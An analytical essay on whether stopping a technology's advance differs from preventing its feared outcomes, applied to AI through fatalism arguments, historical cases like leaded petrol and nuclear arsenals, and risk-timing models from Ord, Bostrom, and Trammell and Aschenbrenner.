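# Halting Technological Progress and Preventing an Inevitable Outcome: Whether the Distinction Is Meaningful

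## Two ways of opposing a technology

Some opponents of a technology want to stop its development. Others accept its development but want to prevent something it may cause, such as mass unemployment or a war. Critics often tell the second group that they are really against progress, or that what they fear will happen whatever they do. If either objection is right, the second group's position is confused, and they must choose between fighting the technology and accepting its consequences. Philosophers of technology have long asked whether the two positions really differ, and artificial intelligence has given the question practical importance.

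People who build AI disagree about whether anyone can steer its progress. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called that progress inexorable but said people can still change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way the technology reaches society: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Six months later, in *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) denied that anyone can steer it either. They were writing for Mechanize, a company that hopes to hasten the full automation of work. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People may put barriers in its way by banning one technology or pushing another, but the barriers "only delay the inevitable".

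Both statements treat a complete halt as hopeless, but they disagree about the order of events. Amodei puts it first among the things people can change, while Barnett and colleagues regard it as roughly fixed. The commentator Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the premise they share. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that technologies follow the money, and that regulation redirects the money by rewarding some uses and punishing others. Amodei and the Mechanize founders all work on the technology they describe as unstoppable, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but does not refute them.

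### The terms

The word "progress" is too broad to be useful here. An *advance* is growth in what a technology can do, however people use it. An *outcome* is a state of the world that the technology may bring about, such as cheap energy, mass unemployment or human extinction. The *trajectory* is which capabilities appear, in what order, how fast and to what end.

To *halt* a technology is to stop its advance, or the advance of a specified part of it, temporarily or permanently. To *steer* it is to change the order, form or use of what people build while the advance continues. In Amodei's bus metaphor, the advance is the bus's motion, the trajectory is its route and speed, and the outcome is where the passengers get off. Amodei thinks the bus could take several routes, while Barnett and colleagues think there is more or less only one.

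### The puzzle about preventing the inevitable

The phrase "preventing an inevitable outcome" looks like a contradiction. An outcome that is inevitable in the strict sense will occur whatever anybody does, so nobody can prevent it. It seems, then, that a campaigner who claims to be preventing such an outcome is wrong either to call it inevitable or to say that the campaign is preventing it.

The argument is valid, but it matters less than it first appears to, because people who call an outcome inevitable usually have some condition in mind, even if unstated. "This dam will inevitably burst" tends to mean that it will burst unless someone repairs it, and there is nothing odd about repairing it. The puzzle arises only for claims that allow no such condition.

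It also matters what the speaker calls inevitable. Amodei applies the word to the advance and can therefore work to prevent a bad outcome without contradiction, provided the advance could happen without that outcome. Barnett and colleagues apply it to an outcome, the automation of practically all human jobs, so they have to show that every available choice leads to it. The question is then how far a technology's advance determines its outcome.

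### Four combinations

Let A stand for "the advance continues" and O for "the outcome occurs". Each may be true or false, which gives four combinations, and there is an ordinary example of each combination.

| | The outcome occurs (O) | The outcome does not occur (not O) |
|---|---|---|
| **The advance continues (A)** | Vehicles improve and multiply, and so do transport emissions | Engines improve, and lead disappears from petrol |
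| **The advance stops (not A)** | Warhead research ends in the 1960s, and a nuclear war is still possible | Human cloning stops, and no cloned people are born |

Leaded petrol is the clearest case of ending a technology's harm without halting progress. From 1922 refiners added a lead compound, tetraethyllead, to petrol to improve engine performance, and by the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained it, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). The lead polluted air, soil and drinking water. It causes heart disease, stroke and cancer, and harms the development of children's brains. People worried about leaded petrol for decades without much evidence. According to Our World in Data, the first clinical studies to show the harm came in 1969, Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol outright in 1986, and Algeria became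 the last in 2021. Over the same decades, carmakers kept making engines more powerful and economical, and the number of vehicles in the world kept growing.

The example shows that an advance and a harm can look inseparable for a long time just because nobody has built an alternative. Lead had been part of the advance, and in 1930 a defender of tetraethyllead could have truthfully said that removing it would make engines worse. That stopped being true once refiners had other ways to make good fuel, and the UN-backed campaign against lead included investment in refinery upgrades.

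With nuclear warheads, by contrast, halting progress would not have ruled out the outcome. If A is the improvement of nuclear warheads and O is a nuclear war with catastrophic effects, O would still have been possible had the United States and the Soviet Union ended all warhead research in 1965 and kept their word. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* lists 31,139 American warheads and 6,144 Soviet ones for that year, far more than a catastrophe requires. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimated that China had about 250 warheads, less than a hundredth of the American stockpile of 1965, and that India and Pakistan had around 100 each. They judged these arsenals large enough to have catastrophic humanitarian and climatic consequences in their regions and beyond.

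A halt to research would not have dismantled any of those weapons or closed the factories, which could have kept making existing designs. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the United States stopped making new weapons in 1990, yet Atomic Archive lists 10,904 American warheads in 1995. No nuclear war has followed, but one remained possible without further advances, which is enough to distinguish halting progress from preventing the outcome.

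Dismantling weapons reduces the danger more directly than ending research does. The world total fell from more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 17,000 in 2013, even though, as Kristensen and Norris note, every nuclear-armed state was still modernizing its arsenal. Someone in 1965 who wanted to prevent nuclear war, rather than stop warhead design for its own sake, would have done better to ask for cuts than for an end to research.

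The two remaining combinations prove less. Transport produces nearly a quarter of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and UNEP expected the share to reach a third by 2050 as the fleet grows. The advance and the outcome have occurred together so far, but that does not mean the advance forces the outcome. UNEP also estimated that combining cleaner fuels with cleaner vehicles could cut emissions by more than 80%.

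With human cloning, neither the advance nor the outcome has happened. Barnett and colleagues grant that people stopped it worldwide, but reply that one generation is too short to tell, since cloning would take many decades to give anyone a real competitive advantage. They may be right. The example shows that a halt can last a few decades, but not whether the advance could have happened without the outcome, because people stopped the advance itself.

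Much depends on how someone describes A and O. If O is "exhaust fumes contain lead", the history of the car is a success for steering, but if O is "traffic harms people's health", it is at best a partial success. A critic can make almost any advance look inseparable from its harms by describing the harms broadly enough, and a defender can make them look separable by describing them narrowly. The description has to come first, and it should match what the technology's opponent actually fears.

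### Content and usefulness

The distinction between opposing an advance and opposing an outcome has content if the advance could occur without the outcome, or the outcome without the advance. For the distinction to be useful, there must also be a policy that people could actually adopt and that would secure the advance without the outcome.

With leaded petrol, the distinction between halting progress and preventing an outcome was always meaningful, because engines could in principle have improved without lead from the start. But for decades the distinction was of little practical use, since the clinical evidence did not exist. Even after the rich countries had acted, 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002, when UNEP began its campaign. The policy had to become available country by country. The claim that a technology can be steered in principle is therefore of little help to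 someone deciding what to support this year.

The word "available" makes the definition hard to apply. A law that would work if every country passed it is not available to a single parliament. In 2025, Amodei predicted that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, their rivalry would make any slowdown essentially impossible. His prediction is about which policies the actors could carry out, and it could be true even if a safe path exists.

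### How the distinction collapses

Suppose the advance (A) guarantees the outcome (O), so that every possible future with A also has O. Then preventing O requires stopping A, so anyone set on the first must also want the second. They may sincerely say they have nothing against the technology itself, but they are asking for the same thing as someone who opposes it outright. In this case, critics who say "you are really against progress" have a point.

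Even then, a small difference remains if O could also occur without A, as in the warhead case, because halting A is necessary to prevent O but may not be enough. The distinction disappears entirely only if O also requires A. Each then occurs exactly when the other does, so preventing O is the same as halting A.

Strict guarantees are rare, and they make little difference to the case for opposing A. If O had a 99% chance of following A under every policy anyone could adopt, a person who dreads O would have almost as strong a reason to oppose A as if O were certain to follow. It is more useful to ask how much the best available policy would lower the probability of O while A continues.

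Some alleged guarantees hold by definition. If the advance is a growing ability to break a certain cipher, the cipher's insecurity is not a separate event that someone could prevent. Most guarantees are causal and need extra premises. For example, Barnett and colleagues' argument that machines able to do every job will replace people depends on competition pushing firms and countries to use them. Such a premise can be false, or people can make it false, and an argument for inevitability is only as strong as its weakest premise. On the other side, Amodei accepts the conditional. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which rejects a pause but calls for slowing down, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

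### Why the question matters for AI

The term *frontier model* comes up constantly in the argument over AI. It means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The set of models that qualify changes as models improve, and there is no fixed public threshold. In the United States, three government bodies are to develop a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency will use to decide which new models count, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

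*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, and arguments about whether to halt AI use the word in this sense. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* defines it similarly and describes it as a stage that is still theoretical. In US government documents, however, the term may now refer to ordinary software. An executive order of 29 September 2026, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but keeps the old legal definition of AI for now.

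*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence (recounted in *RSI Is the New AGI*). People now use the phrase both for a process that has begun and for its end point. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), wrote that it is starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds that this stage "is not inevitable".

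The question has become pressing partly because AI development is speeding up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The same advance could bring both the outcomes people fear, from lost jobs to human extinction, and the benefits they hope for, such as cures for major diseases. A halt would give up those benefits needlessly if the advance can happen without the feared outcomes, but if it can't, trying to steer it would give people false confidence that those outcomes can be avoided.

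The warhead problem has a counterpart here. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if model capabilities freeze at their present level. It cites its model Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one project. Attackers could use a model with that ability too. Such models would still exist after a halt, so anyone who fears AI-assisted cyberattacks needs some further policy.

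Recursive self-improvement complicates the test because it is hard to classify as A or O. Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, treating it as an outcome to avoid while AI continues to improve. To someone who wants capabilities to grow as fast as possible, the same limits are a partial halt. Self-improvement also affects which policies are available, and for how long. Anthropic expects that, under full self-improvement, available computing power or the speed at which AI systems find more efficient methods would set the pace of AI development, while people would mostly move into oversight and checking. Steering requires people who can change what gets built next, and there may be fewer of them then than now.

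## What it means to call an outcome inevitable

People who call an outcome inevitable often don't say when it will happen or under what conditions, or they describe it so loosely that many different events would fit. Whether it makes sense to try to prevent the outcome depends on these details.

An outcome is inevitable in the strict, or *absolute*, sense if it will occur whatever anybody does. Tomorrow's sunrise is a fair example. A correct prediction does not make an outcome inevitable in this sense. Someone may correctly predict that a company will release a new model in March, even though the company could have cancelled the release. According to one diagnosis that Uzquiano describes in *Fatalism*, the fatalist wrongly infers from a proposition's truth that it is necessary.

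Absolute inevitability also differs from causal determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. People's decisions are among the causes in a deterministic world, and a different decision could have led to a different result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, deterministic laws could govern a world in which nothing is fated.

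### Adding a date

Claims that an outcome is absolutely inevitable usually give no date, which makes them easy to defend but not very informative. Fernando Borretti (2026) observes in *On Inevitability* that the word covers the whole future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen over that long a period. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics.

Borretti's remedy is to call an outcome *n-inevitable* if it is bound to occur within n years. Someone might hold, for example, that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. Anything 5-inevitable is also 10-inevitable, but the reverse need not be true. Dated claims can turn out to be wrong. If nobody has built superintelligence by the end of 2036, it was not 10-inevitable in 2026, whereas no missed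 deadline could disprove the undated claim.

Borretti denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, mainly because so few organisations could build it. He counts in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, which must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance slightly. Only the United States and China are in the race. He thinks that when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted nuclear weapons, it would have been much easier to argue that proliferation was inevitable.

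The figure of two companies is debatable, but the argument would work almost as well with six. A small number of decisions could stop the work for now, and a claim of inevitability is false if people could make those decisions, even if they never do. The argument is weaker over the full ten years. If costs fall and many more organisations can build such systems, decisions that could have stopped the work in 2026 may no longer be enough by 2033.

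### Conditions, and where "necessarily" belongs

Many claims of inevitability are conditional. Kidd (2015) examines one such definition for science, under which a correct result is inevitable if any other rigorous and properly resourced investigation of the same subject would also have reached it. A result can be inevitable in this sense even though nobody has to fund the investigation.

It is easy to lose the condition on the way to the conclusion. Let A stand for "AI development continues" and O for "someone builds superintelligence". The sentence "if AI development continues, superintelligence is inevitable" has two readings, which differ in how much of the sentence the word "necessarily" covers:

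- Necessarily, if A, then O. In symbols, □(A → O).
- If A, then O is necessary. In symbols, A → □O.

The standard example of the difference comes from Boethius, a sixth-century Roman philosopher. It is necessarily true that if a man is walking, he is walking, but he is not walking necessarily, since he could have stayed in his chair. In *If Someone is Walking, is He Necessarily Walking?*, Vallicella gives a similar example about knowledge, which he thinks Boethius got wrong. It must be true that if someone knows Tom is walking, Tom is walking, but Tom could have been sitting down.

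Suppose there are only two possible futures. In one, AI development continues (A) and somebody builds superintelligence (O). In the other, governments halt development and nobody builds it. The first reading, that necessarily, if A then O, is true because every future that contains A also contains O. The second reading, that if A, then O is necessary, is false because the future without superintelligence is possible even if the world is heading for the other one. Inferring the second reading from the first is a mistake about the scope of "necessarily".

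Neither reading gives any reason to think that development must continue. To conclude from "necessarily, if A, then O" that O is inevitable, one must add the premise that A is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues accept both premises about the automation of work, whereas Amodei accepts only that the advance is inevitable.

The added premise is easy to supply when the condition lies in the past. Cicero's *On Fate* (reproduced in Latin and English by The Logic Museum) discusses an astrologers' rule that anyone born at the rising of the dogstar will not die at sea. If Fabius was born then, nobody can change that, so Cicero argues that Fabius cannot die at sea if the rule is a true law. Similarly, anyone who accepts the claim "now that people have invented the neural network, superintelligence will follow" has no condition left to change. The condition "if development continues" is different because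 it concerns the future.

The second reading can be true for other reasons. Suppose that nobody can stop AI systems once they can improve themselves. Superintelligence will then be inevitable if development continues to that point. But this claim needs evidence about where that threshold lies, and it gives an opponent a reason to act before anyone reaches it.

### The technological completion conjecture

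In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the *technological completion conjecture*, a very broad conditional claim. If "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", he wrote, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if nobody can build it yet.

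He reasons that there is usually more than one way to reach a capability. If funders neglect one line of research but science in general continues, someone will reach the capability indirectly, or better instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of work would ever produce it. Or people might never develop the only technology that can provide some important capability, even though they could develop it and research continues.

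The conjecture doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order. Bostrom thinks the consequences may depend on that order, as well as on laws, culture, individual choices and chance. He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The conjecture is therefore about how far technology will advance, and it leaves most outcomes open. Suppose viruses far deadlier than any in nature are possible. If the conjecture is true and research continues, people will one day be able to make them, but it does not follow that anyone will release one.

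Superintelligence fits this pattern less neatly. A country can know how to make a bomb and choose not to make one. But if the capability is doing intellectual work far better than people can, arguably nobody has it until a superintelligent system exists. For someone who fears the mere existence of such a system, obtaining the capability is nearly the same as suffering the outcome.

The conjecture applies only if research does not "effectively cease". Someone can therefore accept it and still expect research to end before it has delivered everything, for example because humanity dies out. This condition helps campaigners against AI less than it may seem to, because it concerns research in general. A ban on advanced AI alone would leave the rest of science running, so the conjecture implies that someone would eventually get round the ban or repeal it. A ban that lasted for ever would be a counterexample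 to the conjecture, of the sort Bostrom describes when he imagines a technology that people could develop but never do.

No finite period without a technology could refute the conjecture. It is consistent with decades, or even a thousand years, without cloned people, so it is a poor guide to what will happen within any period a government plans for. Restatements can make it sound stronger than it is. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, refers to all the capabilities that physics allows, without Bostrom's restriction to important, basic ones.

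### Inevitable in kind but not in form

An outcome can be inevitable even though no particular form of it is. Suppose that AI is certain to take over most office work, and that the former office workers will either share in the profits or get nothing. One of these results must occur, but neither is inevitable. In symbols, □(P or Q) does not entail (□P or □Q).

The Stoics, a school of ancient Greek philosophers, compared a person to a dog tied to a moving cart. The dog can walk willingly or be dragged, but it ends up where the cart is going either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, the Stoic Chrysippus probably did not mean that people can affect only how things happen to them, since he thought their actions helped bring outcomes about. Still, the image is close to what Barnett and colleagues believe about technology.

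Some discoveries seem inevitable in the sense that they don't depend on any one person. According to *How fragile was history?*, a post on the EA Forum, someone would eventually have discovered relativity if Einstein had never been born, but nobody would have written *The Brothers Karamazov* without Dostoyevsky. The usual evidence for such claims is that people have often invented the same thing independently. Technologies are probably less inevitable than relativity but more so than the novel, since nature limits what works but still leaves designers with choices.

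When an outcome is inevitable but its form is still open, how comforting that is depends on what a person fears. If AI is bound to replace office workers, someone who fears the poverty that might follow still has a great deal to fight for, while someone who thinks work itself gives life its meaning has much less.

### Inevitability as a matter of degree

Historians who call a war inevitable usually mean that it would have broken out even if many things had gone differently, not that it was logically certain. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem built a definition on this idea in *Historical contingency* (1997), where she proposed that an event is more contingent, and so less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Under this definition, necessity comes in degrees and is separate from causation. A highly contingent event can have ordinary causes, even though slightly different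 initial conditions would have led to a different outcome. The definition also allows human action to make a difference, without requiring an answer to whether people have free will.

In *Nature and history*, a dissertation on the history of science, Bouterse (2016) describes the same idea in terms of paths. An outcome is inevitable if most of the paths history could have taken converge on it, and contingent if they diverge. Outcomes can be contingent even in a fully deterministic world, where histories that start out almost alike may still end far apart. Bouterse's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The First World War was inevitable in this sense if it would have happened even had he survived, and contingent if it depended on the shooting.

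The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand was hard to prevent. In a Central European University thesis, Mykola Bakaiev recounts that six assassins were assigned to kill him that day, and that Gavrilo Princip acted only after two others had failed. Philosophers call an event with several sufficient causes *overdetermined*, and Bakaiev extends the term to cover causes held in reserve, like the other assassins. He argues that such an event is still not bound to happen. Arresting Princip that morning might have achieved nothing, but cancelling the archduke's visit would have stopped all six assassins. Several AI companies racing to build the same system present a similar problem. A rule that binds them all could make a large difference, even if stopping one of them may not.

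How inevitable an outcome looks also depends on which circumstances one imagines changing. An outcome that would occur despite many chance events would not necessarily occur if people deliberately opposed it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in all kinds of weather, but anyone can change the temperature by turning the dial. Similarly, who runs which company and who wins which election might have little effect on whether some AI capability arrives, while a treaty forbidding it might greatly affect whether it does.

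Extreme sensitivity to small changes wouldn't help campaigners either. *How fragile was history?* points out that if tiny changes can lead to any outcome, nobody can foresee what an intervention will do. To prevent an outcome, people need history to be open enough to change but stable enough for their actions to have roughly the effects they intend.

### The Idle Argument

People sometimes take inevitability as a reason to do nothing. The ancient version of this thought is the Idle Argument. Cicero explains the name by saying that anyone who obeyed the argument would live a life of complete inaction. It runs as follows:

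1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

In the third century BC, Chrysippus believed that fate governs everything, but he rejected this argument. He objected to the words "whether or not". You may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, in which case the call and the recovery are fated together, or *co-fated*. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is not fated to have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he will need an opponent.

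Paulo Ferreira's *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?* (2012) translates an even better example from a later report of Chrysippus's views. Someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave a match without a scratch. It would be absurd to expect Hegesarchus to fight with his hands down because of the prediction, since the person who made it did so knowing how well he guards himself.

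According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, Chrysippus's reply seems exactly right, and it works equally well with "necessary" in place of "fated". But it does not refute fatalism. Carneades, a sceptical philosopher of the next century, argued that if earlier causes determine everything, then nothing is in our power, not even calling the doctor. Chrysippus can answer that the call still matters, since you might have died without it. That shows that acting is not pointless, but not that you could have acted differently.

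The reply carries over well to technology when it is applied to humanity as a whole. Nobody can sensibly claim that superintelligence will arrive whether or not anyone builds it. If it comes, it will come because engineers worked on it, investors paid them and governments let them continue. The reply applies to good outcomes too. Even if someone is right that AI will turn out safe because people always fix dangerous technologies in time, people still have to fix it, just as Hegesarchus still has to keep his guard up.

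The reply is less helpful to an individual. Milo needs an opponent to wrestle, but not a particular one, so if his opponent falls ill the organisers can find another. An engineer who resigns from an AI company may be as replaceable as that opponent. Chrysippus accepted that some events are *simple*, meaning that they will happen whatever the person concerned does. Cicero gives his example as Socrates dying on a certain day.

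Scholars disagree about this example. As Ferreira recounts, David Sedley suggested that Socrates could have escaped from prison and still have died on the same day, perhaps after his recapture or from an illness. Susanne Bobzien objected that patients could then again excuse themselves from calling a doctor, since for all they know their own deaths are simple. Ferreira suggests that simple facts may just be events described in more general terms. "AI will change office work" may well come true whether or not a parliament passes a given law, while the more specific "AI will leave half of all office workers without an income" may depend on that law.

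Bobzien's worry remains a difficulty for technology. Chrysippus showed that an outcome can be bound to happen and still depend on what people do, but he gave no way to tell which outcomes depend on whom. Answering that takes evidence about the particular technology, such as how many others could build it and what would stop them. The answer may also change over time. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the arrival of superintelligence will depend less on what any engineer does.

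### When "preventing the inevitable" is a contradiction

Each sense of "inevitable" rules out some aims and permits others.

| What "inevitable" means | Contradictory aim | Coherent aim |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to occur at some time, whatever anyone does | Preventing it for ever | Delaying it, even by centuries |
| Bound to occur within n years, whatever anyone does | Holding it off for more than n years | Choosing when it comes within the n years |
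| Bound to occur if development continues | Preventing it while development continues | Preventing it by stopping development |
| Bound to occur in some form | Preventing every form of it | Preventing the worst forms |
| Insensitive to most changes in circumstances | None | Finding the changes that would prevent it |

Preventing an inevitable outcome altogether is contradictory if "inevitable" means that the outcome, or some form of it, will occur whatever anyone does, whether or not the date is fixed. People may still influence its timing or form. If the outcome is inevitable only under certain conditions, preventing it is an ordinary aim, like repairing a dam to prevent a flood, but it requires changing those conditions. For example, if superintelligence is bound to come as long as AI development continues, only a halt will prevent it. If the outcome is only inevitable to a high degree,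 preventing it involves no contradiction, though it may be very difficult.

The senses can also combine. A speaker who calls superintelligence inevitable may mean that some form of it is very likely to arrive within ten years if companies keep investing at the present rate. Opponents could accept this claim and still campaign to cut the investment or to influence which form arrives.

Barnett and colleagues come closest to calling full automation inevitable in the absolute sense, though not by any particular date, since they allow that barriers could delay it. Even if they are right, a campaign for delay is coherent, and it would not follow that people should automate everything as soon as they can. Borretti compares that inference to deciding to die today because one will die someday.

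## When slowing a technology changes where it leads

Slowing a technology can affect whether a society survives, because survival can depend on how long the society takes to pass through a dangerous period. Postponing a disaster can also be worth something in itself, even if the disaster still comes. A coherent campaign for delay can still seem pointless to people who assume that slowing a technology only postpones the disaster or benefits it will bring.

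### The area under the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, offers a way to measure what a delay is worth. He draws a curve v(t), which gives the value of humanity's existence at each moment t. For a classical utilitarian, v would be all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. If humanity comes to an end T years from now, the total value of its future is the area under the curve:

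V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt

The value of an action is the area it adds or removes. This works only if people can at least roughly add up value over time, and it leaves out other moral considerations, such as personal freedoms.

Ord considers four simple changes to the curve. An *advancement* brings every future stage of humanity forward by d years. It is much broader than the advance of a single technology, since it shifts science, wealth, morals and institutions together. A *speed-up* compresses the curve by a factor s, so that people might achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A *gain* raises the curve by a fixed amount g at every later time, as saving a species might. An *enhancement* multiplies the curve by a factor k, which could happen if better values came to guide humanity permanently.

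In the table, v₀ is the value of a year now, v_T the value of a year at the end, and v̄ the average.

| Change | New curve | Effect on total value, end date fixed | Effect on total value, end date moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | v(t + d) | (v_T − v₀) × d | −v₀ × d |
| Speed-up | v(s × t) | (v_T − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × T | −v̄ × (1 − 1/s) × T |
| Gain | v(t) + g | g × T | same |
| Enhancement | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × v̄ × T | same |

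The effects of advancements and speed-ups, which are approximate and hold for small changes, depend on what ends humanity. Ord calls an end *exogenous* if its date doesn't depend on how advanced people are, as when the sun burns out. An end is *endogenous* if progress causes it, for example through an invention that soon kills everyone. In that case, reaching every stage a year sooner also brings the end a year sooner.

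Here is an invented example. Suppose humanity has four years left, worth 10, 11, 12 and 13 units.

| What happens | Yearly values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 46 |
| Progress comes a year earlier, end date fixed | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 50 |
| Progress comes a year earlier, and so does the end | 11, 12, 13 | 36 |
| One-year standstill, end date fixed | 10, 10, 11, 12 | 43 |
| One-year standstill, end comes a year later | 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 56 |

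Bringing progress forward means skipping the year worth 10. If the end date is fixed, people get an extra year worth 14 in exchange, but if the end also comes sooner, they get nothing. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

The standstill in the last row delays the fatal invention without preventing it. The invention still kills everyone, but the standstill is worth 10 units because people live for another year first. So someone who thinks that progress is certain to end in disaster, and that nobody can stop it for good, still has a reason to slow it down.

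Nobody knows whether the date of humanity's end is fixed or moves with progress. Ord says he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad, only that the usual case for it ignores this question. How likely a fixed date must be to justify advancing progress depends on how much better the later years are. In the example, advancing progress gains 4 units if the end date is fixed and loses 10 if it moves, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a fixed date is above about 71%. Ord points out that if the final years were ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance would be enough.

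Economists often avoid the problem by discounting later years simply because they are later. Reaching good years sooner then counts as an advantage, even if people get fewer of them. Ord finds this troubling because it makes the case for progress depend on giving less weight to whoever is alive at the end.

### Danger from waiting and danger from acting

In the example, the end is certain and only its date is open. Most of the dangers people worry about are uncertain, and for these it helps to distinguish two kinds of risk. A *state risk* builds up with the time spent in some condition. For instance, each year that large nuclear arsenals exist brings some chance of nuclear war. A *transition risk* arises once, during the change from one condition to another. Bostrom drew the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the second kind "step risk". *A simple model of AGI deployment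 risk* credits the term "transition risk" to Ord.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, illustrates the choice of when to develop superintelligence with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect to live many more years. Waiting may be sensible if a better surgeon is likely to become available, but otherwise it only prolongs the patient's exposure to the disease.

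In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) work out what these risks imply for the pace of technology. Their simplest model contains only state risk. At technology level A, h(A) is the yearly risk of a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or does equally complete and permanent damage. Adding up this risk over all future years gives the cumulative risk X. The probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X).

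One can also add up the risk by level of technology. Each level contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the time people spend at it:

X = ∫ h(A) × (dt/dA) dA

A dangerous stage with a risk of 0.2% a year adds 0.1 to X if it lasts 50 years, but only 0.05 if people get through it twice as fast.

Faster progress can raise the risk over the next few years by bringing dangerous technologies sooner, but in this model it never raises the total risk over time, X. If technology eventually makes the world safe enough, X is finite and faster progress reduces it. If not, X is infinite, and a catastrophe is certain eventually, even if progress speeds up temporarily.

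In this model, a permanent standstill makes catastrophe certain because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to one if it continues forever. If a shock sent the world back to its condition in 1924, the yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If the century were repeated enough times, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

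However, this certain outcome has no fixed date. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, roughly the paper's figure for today, a world that stopped developing technology would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century and would last a thousand years on average. The eventual outcome is therefore a reason not to stop technology for ever, but only a weak reason not to stop it for ten years.

### Why the risk might fall

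Nothing in the simple model explains why later technology would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason. Suppose a government can give up some consumption in return for safety. While people are poor, they badly need what they consume. As they get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the government gives up a larger share for safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, in what the authors call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". (The original Kuznets curve describes inequality that rises and then falls as a country grows richer.)

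A simulation that begins in 1949 illustrates this. In it, the yearly risk of catastrophe has reached about 0.1% today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. This optimistic result depends on extra consumption losing its value quickly enough. Otherwise, even this government never gives up enough consumption, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

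The results are less clear for transition risk, the danger that comes from developing new technologies. Suppose each new technology is an experiment with some chance of killing everybody. If that chance is the same however many experiments are under way, running them faster leaves the total risk unchanged. Running them faster raises the total risk if experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, and lowers it if they are less dangerous together.

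Whether slowing a technology changes where it leads depends partly on what kind of safety measures people use. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against any number of biological experiments, while every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI is probably somewhere in between, because many companies can use the same good method for testing models, but somebody still has to examine each model.

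If all the risk is transition risk, a complete halt is the safest course because the later experiments never take place. Slowing down is then a very different policy, since it may only spread the dangerous steps over a longer period.

In the newest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage that also appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, then past some speed, going faster makes survival less likely. A society can therefore move too slowly or too fast, and it would need to measure the risks to know which.

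These results don't apply directly to AI, because they concern an acceleration of all technology together, while an AI company speeds up only its own part. In an example from the 2024 version, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule and only dangerous technology speeds up. Humanity then has about a 14% chance of surviving for good if the dangerous technology grows roughly as the square root of time, but no chance if it grows roughly as time to the power of 1.5.

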